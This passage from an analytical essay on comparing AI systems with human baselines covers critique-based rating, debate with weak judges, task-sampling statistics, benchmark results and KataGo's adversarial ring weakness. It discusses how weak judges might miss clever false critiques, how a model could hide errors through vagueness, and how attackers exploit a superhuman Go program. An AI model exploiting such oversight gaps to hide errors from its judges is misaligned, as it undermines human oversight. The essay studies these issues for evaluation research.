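2. Every other model looks for a flaw in the question or its author's answer. If the judges uphold even one objection, the question drops out.
3. A second model answers the question.
4. The question's author either accepts this answer or points to a specific error or gap.
5. The two models argue about the alleged fault for up to five turns each.
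6. The models that are not involved vote on it. If they don't all agree, people decide.

The second model wins if its answer survives, and the author wins if the judges uphold its criticism or the second model fails to answer. Step 2 makes it risky to commit to a false answer, a strategy that models could benefit from in Han and colleagues' SepaRank. Marro and colleagues then use a Bradley–Terry model to give each system separate ratings for answering and setting questions.

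In a test of eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each model had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. The four strongest models wrote a valid question in every area, but GPT-3.5 did so in only eight, even with up to five attempts at each. Of the 352 questions, 271 were kept. Ratings based on some of these questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

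The ratings for answering had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores on three mathematics contests. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the eight models fell into two groups. The four strong ones scored between 82% and 98% on the contests, and the four weak ones scored below 28%. A ranking that put every strong model above every weak one, but ordered each group at random, would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment shows that the method can tell GPT-5.2 from GPT-3.5, but provides little evidence that it can rank the strongest models, which is where people need it.

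### Can weak judges settle disputes between strong systems?

The procedure borrows from debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. In a debate, two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than either picks a winner. Researchers who study debate mostly want to supervise strong systems, while Marro and colleagues want to rank them.

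Debate can help a weak judge by narrowing the disagreement. Suppose two systems give different results for a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks each for its result halfway through. If those results differ, the disagreement started in the first half; otherwise, it started in the second. Repeating this on the remaining steps leaves a single step after 20 questions, which the judge can check by hand. Marro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2024 by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, which shows that for a broad class of problems, a checker with limited computing power can settle disputes about answers it could not have found.

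Real arguments are messier than calculations, so Marro and colleagues also tested weak judges directly. They replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn, and the ratings for answering stayed in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.98 to 1. But people had settled only 44 of the disputes about answers, and the ratings were based on 1,897 results, so replacing the judges could change little. The human judges had also been free to consult language models.

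In another test, Marro and colleagues treated the judgments of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, as correct. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but the two models agreed on 95.3% of critiques. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

That may be true, but nearly all the critiques in the experiment were sound. When the automated judges were unanimous, they upheld 566 critiques and rejected 10, so a judge who upheld every critique without reading it would have agreed with them in 98% of those cases. The F1 scores from the GPT-5.4 test also imply that GPT-5.4 and the other models almost never agreed that a critique was wrong. A weak judge's hardest job is to reject a clever but false critique of a correct answer, and the experiment contains too few false critiques to show whether GPT-3.5 can do it.

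*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this procedure than with debate, while two groups of stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find it easier to verify a consensus than to choose between two sophisticated opponents. These figures come from only one pair of expert models.

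### When nobody finds a mistake

How much we can trust an answer that survives criticism depends on how good the critics are. Suppose 20% of a system's answers are wrong and judges never uphold a false critique. If the critics find 90% of the wrong answers, only 2.4% of the surviving answers are wrong. If they find 30%, 14.9% of the survivors are still wrong. Nobody can measure the critics' success rate directly without knowing which answers are wrong, and a critic that finds the errors of weak systems may miss the subtler errors of strong ones.

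Marro and colleagues checked whether the surviving answers were consistent to estimate how many wrong answers their critics had missed. They had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of answers from different models to the same question. In 160 pairs, or 4.2%, the two answers could not both be right, so the critics had missed at least one wrong answer in each. The rate was at least 14.5% in pairs that included GPT-3.5, but no more than 0.4% between the four strongest models.

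Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as models improve. This is reasonable, but as with disputed labels, nobody notices a mistake that all the models share. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

A correct answer also loses if it leaves out so much that the judges can't check it with reasonable effort. This rule is sensible because a model could otherwise hide its errors by being vague. But it brings back Manheim's problem, since a system whose sound reasoning is too compressed for its judges to follow gets the same result as one that is wrong. A low rating may therefore reflect poor explanations instead of poor mathematics.

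Many tasks also lack short witnesses. Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn against extending the method to ethical reasoning, creative writing or policy analysis without more evidence. In Manheim's example of an unfamiliar treatment, a dangerous drug interaction would be a witness against the model's recommendation. But if the doctors choose a safe treatment that works less well, nothing in the patient's notes would prove that the model's choice would have been better. A clinical trial might, but it would require measuring outcomes in many patients.

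Even in mathematics, an answer that every critic accepts today may fail next year. Marro and colleagues consider this an advantage, because testers can run stronger critics on the old questions instead of writing new ones. Each rating therefore needs a date and a list of the critics used. Marro and colleagues also acknowledge that the method will stop working if people become unable to check even small claims.

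## How far do results on tested tasks carry over to untested ones?

Suppose a system has beaten fair human baselines on every task in a test. Most people will want to know how it does on tasks outside the test, such as the rest of an accountant's job. The task population of a general claim is the full set of tasks the claim covers. The strongest claim about a task population is dominance, meaning that the system is better than the reference group at every task in it. Nobody can test every task, so a general claim has to assume some connection between the tested tasks and the untested ones.

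### A random sample of tasks

Random selection gives the clearest connection. Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random from the population, and the system beats its baseline on all of them. The calculation is the same as for a problem that people have repeatedly failed to solve. With 95% confidence, the share of the population on which the system falls short is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

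or about 1%, as long as each of the 300 comparisons is reliable. If the system had lost on ten of the 300, the limit would be about 5.6%.

One percent of a million tasks is still 10,000 tasks. Suppose a system is worse than people at exactly one task in a smaller population of 10,000. A random sample of 300 will miss that task 97% of the time, and a tester would have to try 9,500 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random sampling can support a claim about a share of the tasks, but not about all of them. A claim about 99% of them is enough for many purposes, but not if the remaining 1% includes the tasks on which a mistake could kill someone.

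The share also depends on how the tester counts tasks. Suppose a job consists of nine short tasks and one long task that takes 60% of the week. A system that beats people at only the nine short tasks is better at 90% of the tasks but 40% of the work by time.

Benchmarks aren't random samples of work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful attempts to represent paid professional work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Its tasks are realistic because they were built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, but it leaves out all other occupations. Within the 44, work that is hard to write up as a separate assignment was presumably less likely to become a task.

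Spreading a sample over many occupations also leaves few tasks for each. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. Even if those 30 were random and a system won on all of them, it could still fall short on up to 9.5% of that occupation's tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 55 sub-industries with 122 public tasks, or about two each. The best model passes 45.9% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, but the leaderboard has no human score, so we can't tell whether a professional would do better or worse.

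Larger samples are expensive because every task needs a human result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that measuring human performance on GDPval cost about $700,000, at seven hours per task and $75 an hour.

The tasks people do also change. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews mostly by writing questions in advance. Epoch AI expects that if an AI system became better at this, the hard part of the job would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Testing a system on a random sample of last year's work could therefore overstate how much of next year's work it can do.

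### Scores that rise together

Even a poorly chosen sample would be informative if systems that are good at some tasks are usually good at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single general ability, now called the general factor or *g*, explained it. Statisticians estimate such a factor by finding the one number per test-taker that accounts for the most variation in scores.

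In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. AI models show an even stronger pattern. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79.4% on 12 tests, including GDPval, with 96 entries. (The same model with two different reasoning settings counts as two entries.)

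Zhu also predicted each model's score on one test from its scores on the other 11. For four tests of professional or practical work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. This is good evidence that a model that outperforms others on existing tests will also outperform them on a similar new one. It's weaker evidence about an entirely new kind of work, because the predictions for each work test used scores from the other three.

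The correlations may arise partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in another set of models appeared to be a proxy for their size. Krakauer points out that models also differ from a random sample of people because developers design each one to improve on earlier ones, train them on much of the same text and tune them for well-known tests.

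The pattern may also be weakening. On a set of four tests, Krakauer found that the main factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group had only four models, however, so this is weak evidence at best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index, mentions a second pattern that a single overall score misses. Some models are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile so common in Claude models that the paper calls it "Claudiness".

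A general factor is least useful for choosing between the best models. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, randomly divided 12 older benchmarks into two groups of six 500 times. In 92% of the trials, the two groups had different models in first place. Some of these differences probably don't matter, since the top models were nearly tied.

### Correlation leaves the human level open

Even a perfect correlation between two tests doesn't show how models compare with people on both. Consider some invented scores:

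| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 20 |
| Newer model | 60 | 30 |
| Newest model | 70 | 40 |
| People | 55 | 90 |

Among the models, the correlation between scores on test A and test B is 1, so anyone who knows a model's score on test A can work out its score on test B. But the newest model is 15 points ahead of people on test A and 50 points behind them on test B. If every model scored 60 points higher on test B, the newest model would beat people on both tests, and the correlation would still be 1.

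Factor studies can't distinguish these two cases, because the method ignores each test's average score. Zhu, for example, rescaled every test to have an average of zero and the same spread, and included no human scores in the analysis. A high score on the general factor therefore means only that a model is better than most of the other models. If a system beats people on test A, we still need to know how people do on test B before concluding that it beats them there too.

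How a model compares with humans can vary enormously between kinds of work. Epoch AI reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks, such as clicking through a website, than in METR's main results. A model with a horizon of five hours on the main tasks might have a horizon as short as three minutes on the visual ones. Both horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the ratio between them has stayed roughly constant.

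### Testing component abilities

A tester can try to measure the abilities that all tasks depend on instead of sampling tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests are related. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of many narrower ones.

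Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests to measure ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. A system with a full score would have reached AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
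| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The case for testing component abilities separately is that a system with all of them should be able to handle tasks nobody has tested, as a well-educated adult usually can. Separate tests can also catch a missing ability that ordinary task tests overlook, since a system might pass those by using what Hendrycks and colleagues call "compensatory strategies". For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may still manage a short project if all its notes fit into the text it can read at once. It would fail at a year-long job, and a memory test could reveal this early.

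But a system that has the components may not be able to combine them. Someone who can read music, tell notes apart by ear and move her fingers quickly may still be unable to play the piano. The total score can also hide a serious gap, since a system with full marks for nine abilities and none for the tenth would score 90%.

Even a perfect score would not establish superhuman performance, because Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard at abilities that well-educated people frequently have. They deliberately leave out physical skills and specialist professional knowledge, so a system that scored 100% could still be worse at tax law than most tax lawyers. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

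### Do human tests mean the same for machines?

Psychologists can learn a lot from a short memory test because they know how people's results on it relate to their results on other tasks. Researchers have to establish those relationships again for machines, and the test may measure something different in a machine than it does in a person.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three psychological tests for AI models. In one, the test-taker searches for tokens hidden in boxes and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People normally have to remember their earlier moves, but the models received a full record of theirs. Scores run from 0 to 1.

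Eleven people without this record scored 0.96 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. With the record they scored about 0.98, so most of their difficulty was with memory. Several models had the record and still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 with an added text description that contained no new information. A person and a model with the same low score could therefore have quite different problems.

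A format that is easier for people can also be harder for models. In a test of abstract patterns, the models did better with text than with pictures. People got 81% of the picture puzzles right in an earlier study, but small groups got only 43% to 44% right on the text versions that Haznitrama and colleagues wrote. The human samples are small, and newer models may do better with pictures. Still, testing only the text version would give a misleading idea of how the models compare with people at abstract reasoning.

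*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and claims that the general factor in language models has nothing in common with the one in people. It presents this as a theorem, but the theorem is just a list of possible causes, such as correlations in the training data, and an assertion that people don't share them. The paper also calculates that eight models had a chance of about 1 in 10¹²⁰ of all getting 50 out of 50 on a knowledge test by guessing. This is true but only rules out guessing, and a simpler explanation for the scores is that the test was too easy for the models.

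Tests designed for people can still help find specific weaknesses in machines. A result is more convincing if the system scores similarly on several versions of a test and those scores predict how well it does on real tasks.

### What a finished project shows about its parts

A long project can provide evidence about many tasks at once, because someone has to do all of them to finish it. Suppose a project has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. The steps are independent and equally hard, and the system can't retry any of them. If it completes half of such projects, its success rate on each step must be

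0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.986

or 98.6%. The tester has learned that the system is very reliable at the individual steps without testing any of them separately.

Real projects rarely meet these conditions. If the steps differ in difficulty, 98.6% is only the geometric mean of their success rates. One step could fail half the time while the other 49 always succeed. The steps may also depend on a shared skill. If half of all projects require video editing, a system that can do everything except edit video will complete only the other half.

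Retries weaken the inference much more. If the system notices every failed step and can try again, it needs far less reliability to complete half of the projects:

| Attempts allowed per step | Success rate needed per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% |
| 2 | 88.3% |
| 3 | 76.0% |
| 10 | 34.9% |

The system may also find a way around a step. If it can't read a chart, it might find the numbers in the spreadsheet that produced the chart. The client still gets a satisfactory report, but the report is no evidence that the system can read charts. This matters when predicting how the system will do on another project, where there may be only a photograph of the chart and no spreadsheet.

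People also retry steps and find workarounds, so a comparison of whole projects is fair if both sides can do this. But it doesn't show which side is better at individual steps. Suppose people complete 40% of the 50-step projects and the system completes 50%. Under the original assumptions, their success rates per step are 98.2% and 98.6%. If we drop the assumption that all steps are equally hard, people could be better at most steps and still complete fewer projects because they are worse at a few.

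Inferring success on a project from success on its steps is just as risky. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only 7.7% of 50-step projects if it couldn't retry failed steps.

### Equal to experts on one test and far behind on another

Two tests of paid digital work show how poorly results on some tasks can carry over to others. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models' finished work on GDPval was approaching the quality of experts' work. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI.

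The other test is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which measures whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects. It has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. People compare each system's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the system's work is at least as good.

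Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the following rates, the last three from July 2026:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

GPT-5.2 was level with professionals on GDPval but matched them on only one in 40 of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both results could be right, since the tests cover different kinds of work and the freelance projects seem to need more skill with images, video and three-dimensional models. But someone who saw only the GDPval result and concluded that GPT-5.2 was as good as professionals at digital work would have been badly mistaken about the freelance projects.

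The best automation rate has since risen about sixfold. (Import AI (2026) and The Decoder report a slightly higher rate for Fable 5, 16.1%.) Part of the increase may come from the stronger tools that the Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models.

The 15.8% should be compared with what a second freelancer would score, which may be well below 100%, so it doesn't mean that the system has a sixth of human ability. The system has to match the person who did the job, and a second freelancer might often fail to do so. If two freelancers are equally good and there are no ties, each will beat the other half the time.

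### Work outside the benchmarks

Epoch AI argues that GDPval shares a problem with most benchmarks, because its tasks have to be "clean" and close-ended for testers to mark them quickly and regularly. As evidence, it notes that AI's economic effects stayed small after models matched the experts. This is weak evidence about ability, because companies can take years to adopt a tool that already works.

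The article's more direct evidence comes from its author's attempt to have AI do three parts of his job. Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model, but many of the model's predictions came out wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article, but after about 40 comments over two rounds, the author still preferred to start again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of another article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes. He gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of doing each task well enough by the end of 2026.

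This was one person's judgment of three tasks, which he chose partly because they would be difficult. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and the models are now out of date. The exercise can't show what share of his job AI could do, but it does show that a model can reach parity on GDPval and still fail at ordinary office work.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, extend this criticism to the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

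### Questions that a weaker model had failed

The choice of tasks can also make systems look worse than they are. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 questions that 47 experts wrote from real cases about decisions European executives face. One might concern a German company that has to consult its works council, which represents employees, before a staffing decision. The best of six models, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. Experts also answered 33 of the questions and solved 92.4% of those.

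Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should include. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had written them. An answer counted as solving the question if it included at least 60% of the checklist items and averaged at least three out of five for qualities such as reasoning and clarity.

Arnal and colleagues accepted a question only if answers from a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average. Otherwise, the expert had to rewrite the question or the checklist and try again, which took about 30 attempts on average. Stronger models probably share some of Haiku's weaknesses, so they likely scored lower than they would on a random sample of executives' questions. No similar filter removed the questions that experts found easy.

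The human answers also had an advantage, because the experts who wrote them had written the questions and checklists too and knew what the graders would look for. Their answers met 94.9% of the checklist items, compared with 61.9% for Fable 5. The general quality scores, which depend less on knowing the checklist, were much closer, at 4.33 out of five for the experts and 4.14 for Fable 5.

The graders still ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers in 74% of rankings, which is harder to explain away. Arnal and colleagues have good evidence that models often fall short of an expert who knows a case from experience, but little evidence about how often models would fall short in executives' everyday work or how another expert would do on the same questions. Having experts answer questions their colleagues wrote would help fill the second gap.

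### Letting an examiner choose the task

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) objects to fixed tests because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, and because any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The system gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. For example, the system might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

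The test covers some things that most benchmarks leave out, such as learning on the job and responding to corrections. A judge can also look for weak spots, which makes failures easier to find. If a system falls short on 1% of all jobs, ten random jobs have a 9.6% chance of exposing at least one failure. That chance rises to 89% if a perceptive judge can pick ten jobs that each have a 20% chance of exposing one.

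The disadvantage of letting a judge choose the tasks is that a pass has no simple statistical meaning. A tester can calculate a limit on the share of failures after 300 successes on random tasks, but after ten successes on tasks that a judge chose, the limit depends on how good the judge is at finding weak spots, which nobody knows. A judge who understands only office work may never think of a task that the system can't do. Using several judges from different professions would help, as would letting them study the system's earlier mistakes.

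The test would also be slow and expensive, since a skilled person has to do each job for comparison. Once a job is public, developers can train their systems on similar ones, so the judges would need to keep inventing new jobs. And because Ng asks only that the system do as well as a skilled human, passing with a call centre job wouldn't show that a system is better than a good operator.

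## Can a system be superhuman overall and still fail at things people do easily?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and programs have become much stronger since. But they have a weakness that a novice can learn to avoid.

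*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, and it learned only from games against KataGo. An early version got KataGo to end the game too soon, but a simple rule stopped that. The next version got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

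| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence.

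The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

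In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings to start a small share of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the new KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

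| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More training on such positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Extra training on rings left other weaknesses in place. A "gift" attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

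Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, the usual way of training these programs. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets strategies it would not use itself. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current version has the same weakness.

Newer evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength comes from July 2026, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones. It describes steady territorial play in the deciding game and nothing like the ring trick. Three games are weak evidence, since winning two is compatible with any long-run win rate from about 9% to 99%, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He had said before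 the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

The best Go player in the world took two handicap stones to play KataGo in the ordinary way, but a weaker player had beaten an older version after giving it nine.

### Typical play or worst-case play?

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that programs that lose to strong human players shouldn't be called superhuman. This is reasonable if "superhuman" means that no human can win, but KataGo still qualifies if it means playing better than people do against ordinary opponents.

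Tseng and colleagues propose testing whether a program makes game-losing blunders that a human would not make. KataGo failed this test, because people can easily learn to defend against the ring trick. The test is more useful than comparing each player's result against their worst possible opponent. Shin's worst opponent might be KataGo itself, and he expects to lose an even game to it. Shin and KataGo would then both do badly, and we would learn little about who is better.

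How much the failure matters depends on who the opponents are. Suppose a human champion wins 80% of her games against professionals. A program wins 99% against professionals who play normally and 10% against those who know a trick. If a share *q* of them know it, the program's overall win rate is

0.99(1 − *q*) + 0.10*q* = 0.99 − 0.89*q*

The program does better than the champion until about 21% of the professionals know the trick. With prize money at stake, they would all learn it within weeks. An average over past opponents is therefore a poor guide to future results when opponents can choose how to play. An average over past forecasts is a better guide in weather forecasting, because the weather doesn't change in response to a model's weaknesses.

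### Weaknesses that need no attacker

General-purpose AI models also fail at ordinary tasks when nobody is trying to trick them. Several scored close to zero on the hard version of Haznitrama and colleagues' picture-based search test, while people got almost full marks. In August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge but probably below experts at abstract puzzles. Claude Fable 5 matched professionals on fewer than one in six freelance projects, although an older model had already matched experts on GDPval.

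Goldfeder and colleagues relate this pattern to Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers often struggle with what people find easy and do well at what people find hard. They argue that evolution made people good at tasks such as walking because survival depended on them. Chess feels hard because survival never depended on it, although writing a program that beats every human is fairly easy.

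The gaps can also close quickly. On ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same harness. Any list of things AI can't do should therefore include the date it was made.

### Turning several results into one verdict

Suppose people score 70 on each of three tasks, and a system scores 99, 95 and 40. Whether the system is better overall depends on how we combine the scores.

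| Rule | People | System | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: better on every task | – | Fails the third task | System does not qualify |
| Share of tasks won | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | System |
| Equally weighted average | 70 | 78 | System |
| Average with 60% of the weight on the third task | 70 | 62.8 | People |
| Worst result | 70 | 40 | People |
| Decisive contest | – | – | Depends on which skills decide it |

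Dominance is the easiest rule to understand but the hardest to satisfy, because a system fails if it loses even one of a thousand tasks. Counting the share of tasks won avoids this problem but ignores the size of each win or loss, so losing by one point counts the same as losing by 30.

An average takes the margins into account, but someone has to choose the weights. If the first two tasks have equal weight, the system stays ahead unless the third task gets more than 47% of the total weight. The scores also have to be comparable across tasks. A lead of 29 points in translation doesn't obviously make up for a deficit of 30 in detecting gas leaks.

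Even with equal weights, the ordinary average can be the wrong one to use. Suppose the scores are the number of items finished per hour, and a client needs 100 items of each kind, done one after another. People take 300/70, or about 4.3 hours. The system takes 100/99 + 100/95 + 100/40, or about 4.6 hours. The system has the higher average speed but finishes later because it spends more than half its time on its slowest task.

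The worst-result rule suits work in which one bad failure outweighs many successes. It should also apply within each task, because a score of 99 is usually an average over many cases. A program like KataGo could earn that score and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit every time.

A decisive contest, such as competing with a company for customers or fighting an army in a war, needs no weights because the outcome shows which skills mattered. The system leads by 29 points if it can choose to compete on the first task, but its opponents lead by 30 if they can choose the third, much as the Go expert steered games towards rings. Both sides may also be able to cover their weaknesses. If the system could hire people for the third task, its scores would be 99, 95 and 70, and it would no longer be behind on any task.

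Some contests would be very convincing tests, but nobody can safely run them in advance. A tester can let a system compete with a small firm in a simulated market, but a real struggle for control of a country would happen only once. A system that beats a firm might also still lose to a government, which has more people and can change the rules.

### A higher average can be weak evidence

AI researchers face the same problem when they compare models with each other. They often call a new model "state of the art" because it has the highest average score on a set of tasks. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that readers take the phrase to mean something stronger. The paper applies three checks to the model with the better average:

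1. Divide its average lead by the standard deviation of its leads across tasks. The result should be above 0.2.
2. It should win on more than 60% of the tasks.
3. Reversing the ranking should require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

In the three-task example, the system's leads are 29, 25 and −30, which average 8 with a standard deviation of about 33. The first check gives 0.24, and the system wins on 67% of the tasks, so it narrowly passes the first two checks. Removing either of the tasks it wins would put people ahead, but one task is a third of the test, so the system also passes the third check. No winner can fail that check on a test with fewer than five tasks. The checks are lenient, and a system can pass them and still have a serious weakness.

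Oh applied the checks to pairs of leading models on ten leaderboards. Depending on the leaderboard, the model with the better average failed at least one check in 39% to 75% of pairs. The rates were 39% on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench, both tests of language models. The highest rate was in time-series forecasting, where changing only the measure of error raised it from 62% to 75%. Adding tasks didn't necessarily lower the rate, which was about the same on MMLU with seven subjects as with all 57.

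These rates partly result from comparing models with similar scores. On MMLU, the first model led the second by only 0.08%. A comparison is also more likely to fail at least one of three checks than to fail a particular one. Oh claims only that the wording should match the evidence, not that every comparison should pass all three checks.

Oh accepts that an average score helps to identify good models, but notes that someone who wants a chemistry tutor could pick the overall winner and get a model that is weak in chemistry. The paper compares only models, but this problem probably matters more when comparing a model with a person. Leading models tend to be good at similar things, while a model and a person can have very different strengths, so an average leaves out more.

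### Should AI have to match the range of human work?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue against using the range of human abilities as the goal. They say human intelligence isn't general, because people are good at a small set of tasks and don't notice the rest. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They also argue that because resources are limited, a system that concentrates on one task should beat a similar system that spreads its effort over many. Learning to fold laundry wouldn't help AlphaFold, which became very good at predicting protein structures by specialising in them.

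Instead of artificial general intelligence, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. SAI is measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks. In the three-task example, a score of 40 would matter less if the system could reach 80 after a day's training.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people, with limited memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but most possible problems interest no one. A system that could learn every job people do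 would be extremely important even if it failed at almost all other possible problems.

The argument for specialists has a similar gap. It relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. That result concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. But human tasks have a lot in common, such as language and physical objects, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help.

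Testing for SAI also requires human baselines. To show that a system can learn to exceed humans at any human task, a tester has to know how well humans do and which tasks to try. Goldfeder and colleagues want to exclude useless tasks but leave "utility" undefined. Speed of learning can also be misleading. KataGo learned to resist each particular attack with fairly little training, but slightly different attacks beat it again. A novice who understands the trick can handle all the variations. A test of adaptation would therefore have to measure how well what a system learns carries over to similar problems, as well as how fast it learns.

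Still, the proposal is right that a useful system doesn't need every human skill. If an employer can split the work in the three-task example, the system should do the first two tasks and people the third. The average is then 88, which is higher than either could achieve alone, and nobody needs to decide which is better overall.

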